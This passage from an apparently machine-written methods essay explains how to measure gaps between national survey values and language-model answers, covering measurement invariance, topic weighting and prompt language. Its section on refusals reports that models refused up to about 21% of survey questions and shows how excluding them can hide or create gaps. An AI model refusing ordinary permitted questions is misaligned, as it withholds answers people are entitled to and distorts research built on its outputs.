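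Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested these 21 questions in the 20 countries of the survey's first round. The questions were meant to measure ten values, but some of the values were so closely related that the data could distinguish only seven. A seven-value model that required metric invariance fitted reasonably well, scoring 0.91 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. When they also required scalar invariance, the score fell to 0.82 and they rejected the model.

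They concluded that researchers can compare how values relate to other things across all 20 countries, but average values only within smaller sets of countries. Denmark and Spain were comparable once the model allowed $\tau_c$ to differ for five of the questions. In that model, Spaniards placed 0.91 points more importance on security than Danes did.

Alemán and Woods (2016) were more pessimistic about the World Values Survey. According to Wightman and colleagues, they found that the survey's measures of value orientation lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Comparisons such as the one between the United States and Egypt are therefore the least secure.

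Neither study supports comparing country averages, although Wightman and colleagues cite both as evidence that the concepts are stable enough across the countries they compare. An alignment gap depends on the level of people's answers, and Davidov and colleagues rejected the kind of invariance that makes levels comparable. Their data, from 2002 and 2003, also did not include Bulgaria, the lowest-scoring country in the alignment study.

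Some researchers doubt that failing an invariance test matters much. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that failures are largely a result of arithmetic. When a country's average is near either end of a scale, its people's answers have little room to vary, which changes the correlations between questions even if everyone understands the questions the same way. They also found that measures that fail the tests still relate to other variables as theory predicts.

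Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that statistical methods for ordered answer categories can deal with the limits of the scale. They added that using relationships with other variables as proof of comparability assumes what it is meant to show, and gave two examples in which ignoring a lack of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) answered in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof of their claim about scale limits.

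For alignment scores, the argument about arithmetic is a good reason not to treat a failed test as proof that people understood a question differently. The argument about relationships with other variables is less helpful, because if everyone in one country answers half a point higher, the country's alignment score changes but every correlation within it stays the same. Neither argument rules out such shifts in a particular gap.

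Analysts can test measurement invariance for the countries they want to compare instead of relying on a general verdict, though the result can depend heavily on the method. *Using Alignment Optimization to Test the Measurement Invariance of Gender Role Attitudes* examined questions on gender roles from 59 countries in the World Values Survey. A standard analysis found partial scalar invariance in 27 countries, while a newer technique that allows small differences found an acceptable level of invariance in 35. The newer technique is called "alignment", which is unrelated to AI alignment. If a few questions fail the test for a pair of countries, the analyst can remove them and see whether the gap in value alignment scores remains.

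For the 21 descriptions, a simpler check is to subtract each person's average answer from all of that person's answers, do the same for the model, and recalculate the scores. This removes any general tendency to say that descriptions are "like me", so the scores compare only which values people put first. But it would also remove a real difference if people in one country cared more about all the values, so the original scores are still worth reporting.

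When people in different countries understand a question differently, the resulting gap is usually counted in the within-group effect, because it appears even between people who are otherwise similar. But if graduates read a question differently from non-graduates in every country, that difference becomes part of the composition effect.

### Questions that models refuse to answer

An alignment score can't include a question the model won't answer. Refusal rates in the European study ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. People often avoided the same questions. One of the eight questions the study excluded asks people to place themselves on a left-right scale, and about 15% of respondents didn't answer it either.

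Excluding questions can hide a gap or create one. Suppose two countries both average 0.65 on 40 questions, but one averages 0.80 and the other 0.50 on eight additional, controversial questions. The gap over all 48 questions is 0.05. If the model refuses those eight and they are excluded, the gap disappears.

Wightman and colleagues found that restricting the analysis to questions every model answered lowered GPT-5.5's average score from 0.607 to 0.581, while Claude Opus 4.7's hardly changed. When they resampled the models' answers, the gaps between groups remained stable. This is only partly reassuring, because resampling could remove more questions but never restored the eight they had already excluded.

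Because the human answers to the refused questions are available, an analyst can calculate how much those questions could change the overall gap. For each one, the analyst works out the gap between the two countries for every answer the model could have given, and notes the smallest and largest. Suppose the average gap is 0.02 on 40 answered questions, and each of eight refused questions could have a gap between −0.10 and +0.15. The overall gap must then be between (0.8 − 0.8)/48 = 0 and (0.8 + 1.2)/48 ≈ 0.042. If the whole range has the same sign, refusals can't have reversed the result.

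Researchers sometimes change the questions to avoid refusals. Libovický left out questions about personal experiences, health and income, and reworded others, for example by replacing "your life" with "human life". The rewording gets more answers from the model, but people in the survey were talking about their own lives. Where the model will answer both the original and the reworded question, running both would show whether the rewording affects the gap.

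### Which topics the score includes

Even without refusals, the size of a gap depends on the topics the researcher chose. Czolgowski and Iyasele picked the question about God partly because countries differ so much on it. They rejected questions about homosexuality and abortion because models were more likely to refuse to answer them. Their results therefore can't show how large the gaps between these countries are on values in general.

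The European study used every suitable question in the survey, which is fairer, but the survey's designers had decided how many questions each topic would get. Of the 47 questions, 21 were the descriptions of imaginary people, eight were about gender equality, six about climate change, five about trust and three about gay men and lesbians. The other four covered the left-right scale, income differences, European unification and obedience, with one question each. Every question counts equally, so gender equality has eight times the weight of income differences.

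A few topics can therefore strongly influence the gap. If two countries differ by 0.20 on the 11 questions about gender equality and gay rights and by 0.05 on the other 36, the overall gap is 0.085. Without those 11 questions, it is 0.05. Wightman and colleagues suspect that these topics also explain the low scores of religious people, because most models either support equal rights on them or refuse to answer.

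A gap between groups that comes almost entirely from questions about gender equality is a real difference in opinion, but it would be misleading to call it a difference in values generally. It should be described as a difference in views on gender equality. Researchers can avoid this mislabeling by calculating the gap separately for each topic, and then again with every topic given equal weight.

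### The language of the prompt

Wightman and colleagues asked the models all their questions in English, although most of the respondents had answered in other languages. This helps a decomposition because each country's respondents are compared with the same model answers, so any gap between countries must come from differences in people's answers. But a Bulgarian who uses a model in Bulgarian may get different answers from the ones in the study.

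Prompting in each country's own language is closer to how people use the models, but it adds another source of gaps. Let $\bar{A}_c^{\text{En}}$ be country $c$'s mean score against the English answers and $\bar{A}_c^{\text{own}}$ its mean score against the answers in its own language. Then

$$\bar{A}_a^{\text{own}} - \bar{A}_b^{\text{own}} = \left(\bar{A}_a^{\text{En}} - \bar{A}_b^{\text{En}}\right) + \left[\left(\bar{A}_a^{\text{own}} - \bar{A}_a^{\text{En}}\right) - \left(\bar{A}_b^{\text{own}} - \bar{A}_b^{\text{En}}\right)\right].$$

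The first term is the gap with English prompts, which we can divide into a composition effect and a within-group effect in the usual way. The term in square brackets comes from the model changing its answers between languages. If country A's score rises from 0.66 with English prompts to 0.67 in its own language, and country B's rises from 0.60 to 0.65, the gap falls from 0.06 to 0.02, so the bracketed term is −0.04.

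The term may be small in practice. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, Liu and colleagues found that matching the prompt's language to the country improved alignment, but only modestly compared with the lead of Western countries. Libovický reports similar trends with English, German and Czech prompts, although the models were small and the languages are all European. An analyst can calculate the term for any pair of countries by collecting only the model's answers again in each language, since the human data stay the same. Using the survey's official translations avoids differences introduced by a new translation.
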